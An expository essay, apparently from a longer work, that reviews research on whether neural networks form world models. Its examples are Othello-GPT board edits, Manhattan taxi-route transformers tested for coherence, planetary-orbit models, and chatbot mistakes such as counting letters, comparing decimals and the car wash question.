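An unreliable steering vector is weak evidence against a world model, because the vector for a trait may mix several concepts that the model represents well separately. But the same unreliability makes a few striking examples much weaker evidence for a world model. An edit that works for spiders and ants may fail for other animals, and one that works for countries may fail for numbers, so researchers need to report how often the edit succeeded in each category and how often it had the opposite effect.

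### Correct parts and an incoherent whole

Even an edit that always works for the right reason tests only one part of a model's representation of the world. Suppose a model stores, for every pair of cities, which one is further north. An experimenter reverses one stored comparison at a time, and the model's answer about that pair changes every time. This would be excellent evidence that the model uses each comparison, but it would not show that the comparisons are consistent with each other. The model might have stored that Paris is north of Lyon, Lyon is north of Marseille, and Marseille is north of Paris, which cannot all be true.

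Three cities form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers about which city in each pair is farther north. Six of those sets are consistent with some order from north to south. Ten cities form 45 pairs, which allow about 35 trillion sets of answers, but only about 3.6 million of them, or one in ten million, are consistent with an order. The edits would work equally well on consistent and inconsistent sets.

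To test whether a model has a single map, the experimenter has to change one comparison and check the others, because more edits of the same kind don't settle the question. If it does, and the edit moves Marseille north of Paris, then Marseille must also be north of Lyon, which is south of Paris. If only the edited answer changes, either the model stores the comparisons separately or the edit reached only one use of the map, just as weight edits seem to reach only one use of a fact.

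### Controls, applied to one disc

The Othello edit from earlier shows what a convincing experiment would need. The input contains only Black's opening move, D3, which turns the disc on D4 black. The experimenter then turns D4 white again inside Othello-GPT. Othello's rules determine what should happen after this edit and after two comparison edits.

| Discs turned white inside the network | White's legal moves |
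|---|---|
| None | C3, C5, E3 |
| D4 | C5, D2, D6, E3, F4 |
| E4 | C2, C3, C4, C5, C6 |
| D4 and E4 | C2, C5, C6, D2, D6 |

One control is to add random vectors of the same size. This matters most for suppression, where the predicted result is often just worse performance. It matters less here because the prediction is specific. If a random vector made the network output five of its 60 tokens at random, they would be the right five about once in 5.5 million attempts.

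Editing the wrong target is a stricter test because it still changes something meaningful. Turning E4 white instead of D4 should produce a list of moves that shares only C5 with the list for the intended edit. Li and colleagues ran an equivalent test by editing different squares on 2,000 boards and comparing each result with the legal moves for that board.

Experimenters also need to check an edit for side effects. For example, moves at C5 and E3 should stay legal after the edit to D4. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned checklist applied to the Othello work, lists off-target effects as untested. This is too harsh, because the error score of Li and colleagues covers moves anywhere on the board. But that score can miss a change to a disc that doesn't affect the next move. Baldwin found that flipping A1 also flipped B2, so an experimenter should read all 64 squares after each edit.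 In a language model, the equivalent would be to ask about unrelated facts and test other abilities.

The edit should also have no effect when the board is already in the desired state. D4 is already black, so setting it to black should leave the legal moves at C3, C5 and E3. The method of Li and colleagues passes this test almost automatically, because it stops once the probe's output matches the desired board. Adding a fixed direction, as Nanda and colleagues did, could push the activation too far. A related test is to double the strength of the edit that sets the disc to white. The legal moves should stay the same as at the original strength, because the disc is already white, whereas a vector like Hewitt's might start to have a different effect. Mechanistic Validity notes that the original study does not report results for a series of strengths.

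Testing on held-out questions guards against a direction that was tuned to produce the answer. The Othello edit does well here because its probe was trained to recognise discs, not to predict which moves should follow. The edited position also can't occur in a real game, so the network can't have memorised the moves for it. But this makes it harder to rule out that the edit activated a route that is dormant in real games, because an impossible board has no ordinary activations to compare against. A fairer check would be to edit the board in one game to match a board from another, then see whether the activations of later neurons stay within their range in real games that reach that board.

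Turning both discs white tests whether the network combines separate edits into one board. Mechanistic Validity objects that the network may contain only independent features that happen to correlate with the board. If each edit only made its own list of moves more probable, the combined edit would also favour C3, C4, E3 and F4, all of which are illegal when both discs are white. The network has to use the two discs together to get the right five moves. The closest existing test is Baldwin's replacement of the entire board, which worked in the example he shows.

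## Testing coherence from behaviour: the Manhattan street map and planetary orbits

Editing one disc or one comparison at a time can check only a few of the relations that a coherent model must respect. Researchers can test a model's outputs without access to its activations, so they can run thousands of tests and look for answers that contradict each other. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, with transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost never made an illegal turn, but their routes implied streets that could not exist.

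### Turn by turn through Manhattan

The researchers used records of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions such as N, NE and W, followed by a token that marks the end of the ride. The examples do not include the intersections along the way.

The researchers trained one model on 2.9 million shortest routes. They trained a second on 31 million routes that were only roughly the shortest, because they randomly varied the street lengths to imitate traffic. They trained a third on 91 million random walks, in which the taxi wanders before it arrives.

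By the usual measures, all three models learned the city's street map. The direction they ranked highest was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of the complete routes they generated were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes recovered the taxi's current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time.

But legal next moves can be very weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

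### Two routes to the same corner

A better test comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory. Two situations differ if some sequence of moves is possible in only one of them, though that sequence may be many moves long. If two routes lead to the same situation, exactly the same sequences must be possible after both.

Imagine nine corners in three rows of three, joined by two-way streets. One street is missing, the one that would lead east from the middle corner. A taxi starts in the south-west and has to reach the north-east. The routes E, N and N, E both bring it to the middle corner. From there it can continue with N, E or with W, N, E, E, but not with E, N, and it makes no difference how it arrived. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the next turn:

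| Next turn | Legal? | After E, N | After N, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | yes | 70% | 68% |
| W | yes | 15% | 16% |
| S | yes | 14.8% | 12% |
| E | no | 0.2% | 4% |

The most probable turn after both routes is N, which is legal, so the model passes the usual test. Vafa and colleagues instead say the model accepts a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%. By this standard, the model accepts E after one route but not the other, even though the taxi is at the same corner with the same destination.

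Their compression test looks for such disagreements. They generate 30 complete continuations after one route, and the pair fails if any turn in them has a probability of 1% or less after the other route. If the continuations are generated after the route N, E, the chance that at least one of the 30 begins with E is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or 71%. If they are generated after E, N, none begins with E and the test misses this disagreement, so the scores are upper bounds.

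The distinction test uses pairs of different situations. Two corners on the same avenue may allow the same next turns, but if one is three blocks from the avenue's northern end and the other is five, only the second allows four moves north. Recall is the share of such distinguishing sequences that the model accepts from the corner that allows them and rejects from the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct on the actual street map.

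| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Roughly shortest | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model almost always distinguishes different situations, but in half the pairs that share a situation, it treats that situation as two different ones. Its compression score was 100% when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn, so the disagreements appear in later turns.

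The compression test is very strict because, with continuations of 50 turns, a pair passes only if all 1,500 turns clear the threshold. If mismatches were evenly spread, a rate of about one in 2,200 turns would fail half the pairs. However, Vafa and colleagues report that the number of continuations hardly affected the scores, which suggests that the mismatches are concentrated in certain pairs.

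### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the models' routes. They generated routes for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, and wrote an algorithm to build a map from them, using real streets wherever it can. When a route contains an illegal turn, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the taxi legally follow the rest of the route for as long as possible. The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled north-west that led east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others.

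To test whether a model with a perfect map could produce the same distortions through a few errors, the researchers took valid routes and changed a random direction in about 20% of them, the share the model had got wrong. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's was.

They also replaced some of the models' turns with other legal turns, as if the driver had met a closed road. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of the turns at random reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing half of them reduced it to zero. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when half the turns were replaced at random, and 74% when three quarters were. When three quarters were replaced with the legal turns the model had ranked lowest, 51% of its routes were valid.

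Not every model fails these tests. The Othello network trained on random games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on both distinction measures. Researchers had already successfully edited this network's internal representation of the board. The network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression, and replacing 1% of its moves at random made a third of its games invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique solution, but scored only 21% on compression. In this test, a pair passed if the model gave the same answers for both about whether each of five further statements was possible. A model that represented the situation correctly both times but misjudged 16% of statements at random would also score about 21%, so the result may reflect reasoning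 errors rather than inconsistent representations.

### Opening the random-walk model

In a preprint from September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the random-walk model. They averaged the activations for each intersection to find its direction. Using these directions, they correctly identified 99.6% of the intersections on at least 90% of visits.

They tested whether the model uses this information by moving the taxi inside the network. In each scene, the taxi is at an intersection X, one turn from its destination. Another intersection T is also one turn away, but in a different direction. If u_X and u_T are their directions, the edit at layer 11 is

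h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X.

The edit succeeds if the model's next turn would take a taxi from T to the destination. It succeeded in 93.0% of 200 scenes, compared with 0.0% without an edit and 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. A stored list of legal turns for each intersection would not be enough to produce this result, because the correct turn also depends on the destination.

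Beckmann and colleagues had chosen the layer and the strength of the edit on the same 200 scenes, which may have inflated the result. But they also tested all 24,877 suitable scenes. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections that could serve as T, the edit worked in more than half the scenes.

The model also seems to represent the streets. For each of the eight compass directions, the researchers trained a probe to predict which intersection a turn would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections they had not been trained on. In a more direct test, the researchers inserted an intersection into an otherwise averaged input, gave the model a turn, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection's direction grew most, out of 4,516 candidates, for 76.6% of the streets.

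Beckmann and colleagues also found a circular representation in the model of the direction to the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way with a median error of 18°. Removing the compass reduced the share of distant destinations reached from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns remained legal, so the model can follow the streets without this representation.

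### How a correct map produces illegal turns

The directions for different intersections overlap. On average, each is about 48° from its nearest neighbour, so a signal of strength 100 for one intersection also registers as about 67 for its neighbour. If the signal weakens and random variation adds enough to the neighbour's signal, the model acts as if the taxi were in the wrong place.

Many of these mistakes are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. When the model confuses two such intersections, a turn that is legal at one is also legal at the other, and the model can recover its position from the previous few intersections. An illegal turn becomes likely when the model confuses the real intersection with a less similar one, or with several at once.

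Most illegal turns occurred in situations that the model had rarely seen. Training rides typically began 9 turns from their destination, but the starting points and destinations that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map were typically 32 turns apart. Situations in which the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go accounted for 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of test rides, but 57.4% of the illegal turns that ended test rides.

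Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the activations after both routes indicated the correct intersection. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 98% when the destination was at most four turns away and 17% when it was more than 60 turns away. If the model had treated the ends of the two routes as different places, the score should have been low for nearby destinations too. The failures seem to arise later, when the model stops tracking the taxi's position correctly on a long trip.

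Finally, the researchers added the direction of the correct intersection after every turn. In this test, detours replaced the turn with the model's lowest-ranked legal alternative three quarters of the time.

| Test | Original model | Correct position strengthened | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Destinations reached despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
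| Pairs that pass the compression test | 52.4% | 69.1% | 35% |

### How far the reply reaches

The repair leaves about three quarters of the failures on detours, even though the model receives the correct position at every turn. This doesn't prove that the map is faulty, because a single edit at one layer may be too weak to keep the position clear throughout the network. But the improvement is also weaker evidence for the map than it seems, because the direction for an intersection directly promotes its legal turns. Strengthening that direction should reduce illegal turns even if the model has poor knowledge of where those turns lead.

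A more serious limitation is that the faithful map appears only with random-walk training. Using the same measure that gave 99.6%, Beckmann and colleagues could identify 12.7% of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on roughly shortest routes. These figures are low partly because of the method. In a separate test on the shortest-route model, averaged directions identified the current intersection 53.9% of the time and a trained probe 92.3%, which agrees with the probe result of Vafa and colleagues. The model encodes the current intersection but makes little use of it in this form. Editing the taxi's location inside the model worked in 26.8% of scenes for the shortest-route model and 31.5% for the roughly-shortest-route model, compared with 3.8% and 6.3% without the edit.

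So the original conclusion largely holds for two of the three models. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the model trained on roughly shortest routes processed 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, while the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion. The variety of routes seems to matter more. Random walks reach the same corner in many ways and leave it in many directions, whereas shortest routes use a small, regular set of turns. The gap between the two Othello networks follows the same pattern.

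The preprint also needs independent confirmation. Even with a correct map, a model that loses track of its position on long trips still gives inconsistent answers.

### Training the activation to summarise the past

If tracking the position is the weak point, a different training method might help. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it has little reason to keep a compact summary of where the taxi is. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such a reason. They train a small second network f to predict the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the next token:

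ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

The transformer learns both to make this prediction accurate and to predict the next token. For a taxi, f takes the current activation and the turn "N" and predicts the activation one block further north. Because f has no access to the earlier turns, the current activation must contain whatever matters about them.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if training fully achieves both aims, each activation contains all the information from the past that is needed to predict the future. This doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same corner produce the same activation, because an activation that recorded the whole route would also satisfy the theorem. The method is likely to produce compact summaries, but this hasn't been proven.

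They trained transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data, whereas Vafa and colleagues used one. Compared with ordinary training of the same length, the method raised the compression score from 65% to 71% and the share of valid routes under random detours from 85% to 95%. A model trained to predict several tokens ahead also produced valid routes 95% of the time with detours, but its compression score was 64%. The map drawn from the routes of the model trained with the new method had few false streets, and most of them were short.

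Beckmann and colleagues later tested the published versions of these models and found smaller differences in behaviour. Compared with ordinary training, the new method raised the compression score from 52.3% to 55.6% and success with adversarial detours from 77.5% to 78.5%. The internal differences were clearer, with probes for where a street leads rising from 81.9% to 94.8% accuracy, and the share of steps on long trips where the model got its position wrong falling from 0.56% to 0.24%. The training method seems to improve the map and the tracking, but has only a modest effect on the tests that first cast doubt on them.

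### Orbits without gravity

A taxi model only has to represent the streets, but a model of planetary orbits could also learn the one short law that explains them all. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer with 109 million weights learns that law when trained to predict orbits.

They simulated ten million solar systems and gave the model the positions of the planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. This is roughly what Kepler achieved when he described the orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

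F = G m₁m₂/r².

The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, giving it the correct value at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor, although a model that already computed something like the force should need few examples. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They found a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't contain the distance. When they used the predictions of a simpler learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

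The five formulas are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. A search for a formula always returns something, even if the predictions are merely inaccurate, so the model need not contain five laws of gravity. Also, a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so a model can't infer that mass, which is needed to calculate the force, from the positions. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this by including two points from each test orbit in the training data, with the correct force. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the model still didn't recover the law.

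In a more general test, the researchers created 100 small sets of examples. In each set, the correct output was a different function of the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set. If the model organised orbits by these quantities, the copies should have given similar outputs for orbits with similar values. Instead, the copies often gave similar outputs for very different orbits and different outputs for similar ones.

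Othello models tested in a similar way tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on something cruder than the board. But the random-walk taxi model also groups intersections by their legal turns and can still tell nearly all of them apart, so such grouping is poor evidence that a model lacks a detailed map.

### Ellipses or forces

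In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a different result by changing how the model is trained. They first examined why the original model failed. It receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, whose activations are random at the start of training, so neighbouring positions are initially as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, the best linear map from the tokens to the coordinates accounted for only 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate positions, the model can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

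Liu and colleagues therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the model to correct these errors, and it then predicted orbits better than models that used tokens.

The model's representations depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions and about 90% of the variation in the force. With only two positions, they accounted for about 90% for the ellipse and 99.9% for the force.

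Newton's law explains why two positions are enough. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are successive positions and Δt is the short time between them, then approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ − Δt² GM r₁/|r₁|³,

where M is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. A network that receives only r₀ and r₁ has to compute something like the last term. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

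The same equation makes the probe results weaker evidence that the network represents the force. Rearranged, it gives the horizontal and vertical parts of the force as sums and differences of the network's two input positions and its predicted one. If the network represents those three positions, a linear probe can compute both parts itself. The overall strength of the force is not such a sum, so finding it is better evidence. However, Liu and colleagues didn't edit the force inside the network and check whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly. Their data also contain a single planet and a sun of constant mass, so the network never has to learn how the force depends on the masses, which the original task required.

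The study does show that a network can fail a test for Newton's law and still have a model of orbits. An ellipse with the right dimensions correctly describes a planet's path, and a network that computes it and uses it to predict the next position would have a world model of that path, though one of little use for answering questions about forces. The networks with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately than those with two, so training for better predictions favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. It is unknown whether the original model had also found ellipses.

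### What the output leaves open

Contradictory answers prove that a model's behaviour is incoherent, but they don't show why. The model may have a wrong map, may have lost its place on a correct one, or may use a different description from the one the experimenter had in mind. Consistent answers can also mislead. Early in the training of one taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 40% when only 1.8% of its test rides stayed on real streets. Two routes to the same corner often led to the same wrong continuations.

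Better experiments on the output could still narrow down the explanations. Without changing anything inside the model, the researchers found that the compression score fell from 98% to 17% as the destination moved further away. This suggested that the problem was with long trips rather than the corner where the routes met. Looking at the activations then confirmed that the model represented the corner correctly. For commercial models whose weights are secret, outside researchers can usually run only experiments on the output.

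Losing track of the taxi's position might also explain the map with the impossible streets. Vafa and colleagues compared it with a map drawn from valid routes with random errors, but a driver who has lost track of the taxi takes turns that would be right somewhere else until he notices. A fairer comparison would simulate a driver with a perfect map who sometimes mistakes one corner for another with similar turns, mostly late in long trips. If the algorithm produced the same impossible streets from his routes, they would not be evidence of a faulty map. Losing track of the position could not be the whole explanation if the result was close to the real Manhattan.

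## Simple mistakes by capable models

Vafa and colleagues had to generate thousands of routes to find the contradictions in the taxi models, but anyone who uses a chatbot may come across simpler mistakes. Chatbots have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and advised people who wanted to wash their car to walk to the car wash. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, thinks such mistakes show that they lack a reliable model of the world.

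Marcus makes this argument most fully in the essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025). He defines a world model as a lasting internal representation of the things in some part of the world, which the system updates as they change. A conventional chess program has one, because it stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. Chatbots can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves, which suggests to him that they keep no such record of the board.

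The argument rests on models failing to apply fluent general knowledge in easy cases, not on any single mistake. People make mistakes too, but someone who can explain how a bishop moves rarely moves it like a rook. A large store of text patterns would explain the models' failures well, because statements of a rule and applications of it are different kinds of text, and a model could learn to produce one without the other.

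Marcus makes a separate argument about reliability in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), where he dismisses systems that can't do arithmetic or solve the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one, and eight discs take at least 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves. A player who gets each move right 99% of the time would finish without an error in only about 8% of attempts, so failing is weak evidence that the player doesn't understand the puzzle. Marcus accepts that many people fail at eight discs, and replies that we build computers to do better than people. Reliability is a fair demand on a product, but a model's failure to meet it doesn't show what the model represents.

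### Letters and decimals

When users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", many chatbots of 2023 and 2024 answered two. A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so it can count the letters only if it has learned how each token is spelled. Similarly, someone who has only heard the word may misspell it and still know what a strawberry is. Counting is much easier if the model first writes the word out letter by letter, because each letter then becomes its own token. Companies have since replaced the models that made these mistakes, so the examples are poor evidence about current models.

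Tokenization also seems to explain the mistake with decimals. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 9.11 often becomes the tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 becomes "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens as whole numbers will rank 9.11 above 9.9, because 11 is larger than 9.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model's answer can change when only the text around the numbers changes. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1 whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered correctly when the prompt was a plain question followed by "Answer:". It answered wrongly when the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, and almost always answered wrongly in its official chat format. Sandoval ran each prompt format 1,000 times, but with randomness switched off, so the repetitions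 add little.

The same model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, and 3.4 with 3.25 in both formats that Sandoval tested on these pairs, although comparing the last tokens would have given the wrong answer for these pairs too. Sandoval tested only five pairs, and the paper's text and table give different counts of the pairs that cause the error. If the result holds up, something about particular numbers, such as 9.11, must contribute to the mistake.

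In 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found a likely cause of this mistake. Its researchers examined which neurons were active when the same Llama model compared 9.8 with 9.11. Some of these neurons normally respond to dates, such as that of the September 11 attacks, and others to Bible verses. In both contexts, 9.11 comes after 9.8, because 11 September is later than 8 September and verse 11 comes after verse 8. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model answered correctly. Across a larger set of comparisons, suppression raised its accuracy from a little over half to about three quarters.

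Unlike most suppression experiments, this one improved an ability instead of removing it. Almost any damage can remove an ability, but random damage would rarely improve one. The result suggests that the model can compare decimals, but that a competing interpretation of the same characters interferes.

However, because there are only two possible answers, suppression could improve accuracy without making the model better at comparing numbers. It might just make the model favour the number with fewer digits, which would be right for 9.8 and 9.11 but wrong for 9.2 and 9.31. A convincing repair has to work for both kinds of pair. About a quarter of the answers remained wrong, so dates and verses can't explain all of the model's errors.

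### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a social media post showed four chat assistants answering whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The AI company Opper put the question to 53 models for its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. On the first attempt, 42 of them recommended walking, according to Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, a Romanian news report on the test. Only five recommended driving in all ten of their later attempts.

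Some of the correct answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Two models from Perplexity recommended driving because walking burns calories that people have to replace with food, and producing that food causes more pollution than driving 50 metres. Their reasoning did not appear to take into account that the car has to be at the car wash.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question by choosing between two buttons, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the models did better than that over ten attempts. Presumably almost all of the other 28.5% knew that a car wash needs a car, but answered before thinking about it. A single wrong answer from a model could have a similar cause.

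Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, designed a better test. They point out that "drive" is also the answer of a model that always recommends driving. To separate this habit from an understanding of the situation, they compare two versions of a question. In one, the person wants to wash the car. In the other, the person wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so the car can stay at home. They define selectivity as

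S = P(drive | the car must be there) − P(drive | the car need not be there).

A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always takes the car's role into account scores 1 − 0 = 1.

They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday decisions. In most pairs, the two versions differ by only a word or two. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp changes whether someone can carry it. Human raters had to agree on the better action in each version. The table shows how often some of the models, tested in July 2026, chose the action that meets the hidden requirement, such as driving.

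| | When the requirement applies | When it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human score is probably too high, because the same raters' judgements decided which pairs to include. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so a test with only the first kind of question would have given it a perfect score. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually still followed the requirement after the edit had removed it.

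Models also still make the original mistake. The ten models chose the right action only 73% of the time when some object had to be present, as at the car wash, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving in only 46% of trials on average.

### How distance competes with the car

Li and colleagues also measured how the answer depends on distance in seven open models. For each distance d, they calculated

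s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They did this for a car wash and for a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that understood the situation would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape. The models' answers favoured walking less as the distance grew, and mentioning the car wash lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. In six of the seven models, this wasn't enough to outweigh a short distance, and their answers switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car affected the answers, but as one factor among others.

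The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. At 10 metres, its score for the coffee shop was only +0.9, and the car wash lowered scores by about 2.5 on average, which gives roughly −1.6. Driving was therefore about five times as probable as walking. The model was right mainly because it had little preference for walking even to the coffee shop.

Li and colleagues argue that a model guided by the requirement that the car be there would have a flat curve, which seems too strict. Someone who knows the car has to be there would drive at any distance but could still see 100 kilometres as a further reason to drive, so the curve only has to stay below zero. The coffee shop case is better evidence than the slope that GPT-OSS-120B was right for a poor reason. The researchers also measured these probabilities without letting the models write out their reasoning,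 so the curves reflect something closer to a first reaction than a considered answer.

### Knowing the requirement and ignoring it

A model that recommends walking to a car wash may still know that the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions, using 20 trials for each. Without instructions, the model never recommended driving. It did so in 30% of trials when told about the user's car and where it was parked, and in 85% when instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering, although that instruction added no facts about the car. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge and used it more often when it first had to state the goal.

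*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Sonnet 4.6, found that the same instruction produced the right answer in all 100 trials when used on its own, but in at most 30% of trials when it was part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in products. With one such prompt, the model mentioned in seven of 20 trials that the car had to be at the car wash, but recommended driving in only two of the seven. In four other trials, it recommended driving without mentioning that requirement.

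If a model answers this one question correctly after being given an instruction, that also doesn't prove the instruction improved its reasoning, because it might just make the model more likely to recommend driving. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three general instructions on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04.

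*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. Each request contains irrelevant numbers that seem to call for a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and refused to go along in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight models stayed below 30%. Models did worse the more irrelevant numbers a request contained. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* similarly reports that irrelevant numbers in mathematics problems lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65%.

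These rates don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu, Xue and colleagues kept requests that caused failures and rewrote ones that a strong model handled correctly. Some failures may also occur because models play along with an absurd request.

They argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't apply it. To test this, they took cases in which four of the models had mentioned the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task. More than 90% of the answers were correct. This supports their explanation for those cases, but the models had already identified what was wrong in them. The test leaves out cases in which a model never mentioned the problem, which were about three times as common for Claude Opus 4.6 (41.1% of requests compared with 13.2%). Some of those may well reflect missing knowledge.

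The study also overstates how often models ignore a problem they have noticed. Its figure of 86.2% for GLM-5.1 leaves out the cases in which the model noticed the problem and refused. GLM-5.1 refused in 27.1% of all cases and noticed the problem but complied in 44.0%, so it complied in about 62% of the cases in which it noticed. The same correction lowers the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 from 53.1% to about 20%.

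### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between stating and applying a rule more directly in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use each one. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line must rhyme with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

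The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their average failure score was 55% for recognising examples of the concept, and 40% each for producing and editing examples. The researchers scaled the recognition score so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, counts as 100%. A score of 55% therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong.

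This is still a high rate for concepts the models had just defined. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a correct definition is good evidence of understanding in people because people who answer the usual test questions correctly rarely misunderstand the concept. If a model can fail in ways that people don't, passing a test designed for people is weaker evidence that it understands. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates don't describe newer ones, but this argument doesn't depend on the rates.

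An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues suggests how a model can state a rule that it does not apply. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used at least two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum from the rough size of the two numbers, while the other computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 has the right last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

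Training can easily teach a model to describe one method of arithmetic and use another. The model learns to describe the school method from text about arithmetic, and it learns to calculate, by whatever method works, from having to predict the answers to sums. Nothing in that training requires the description to match the calculation. The same could be true of rhyme schemes, since a model can learn the definition of ABAB from textbooks and learn to write poems from examples.

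### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

A language model that doesn't add by the school method may have no general method at all, as Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They traced how several language models solve short arithmetic problems and found that a small share of the neurons does most of the computation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely.

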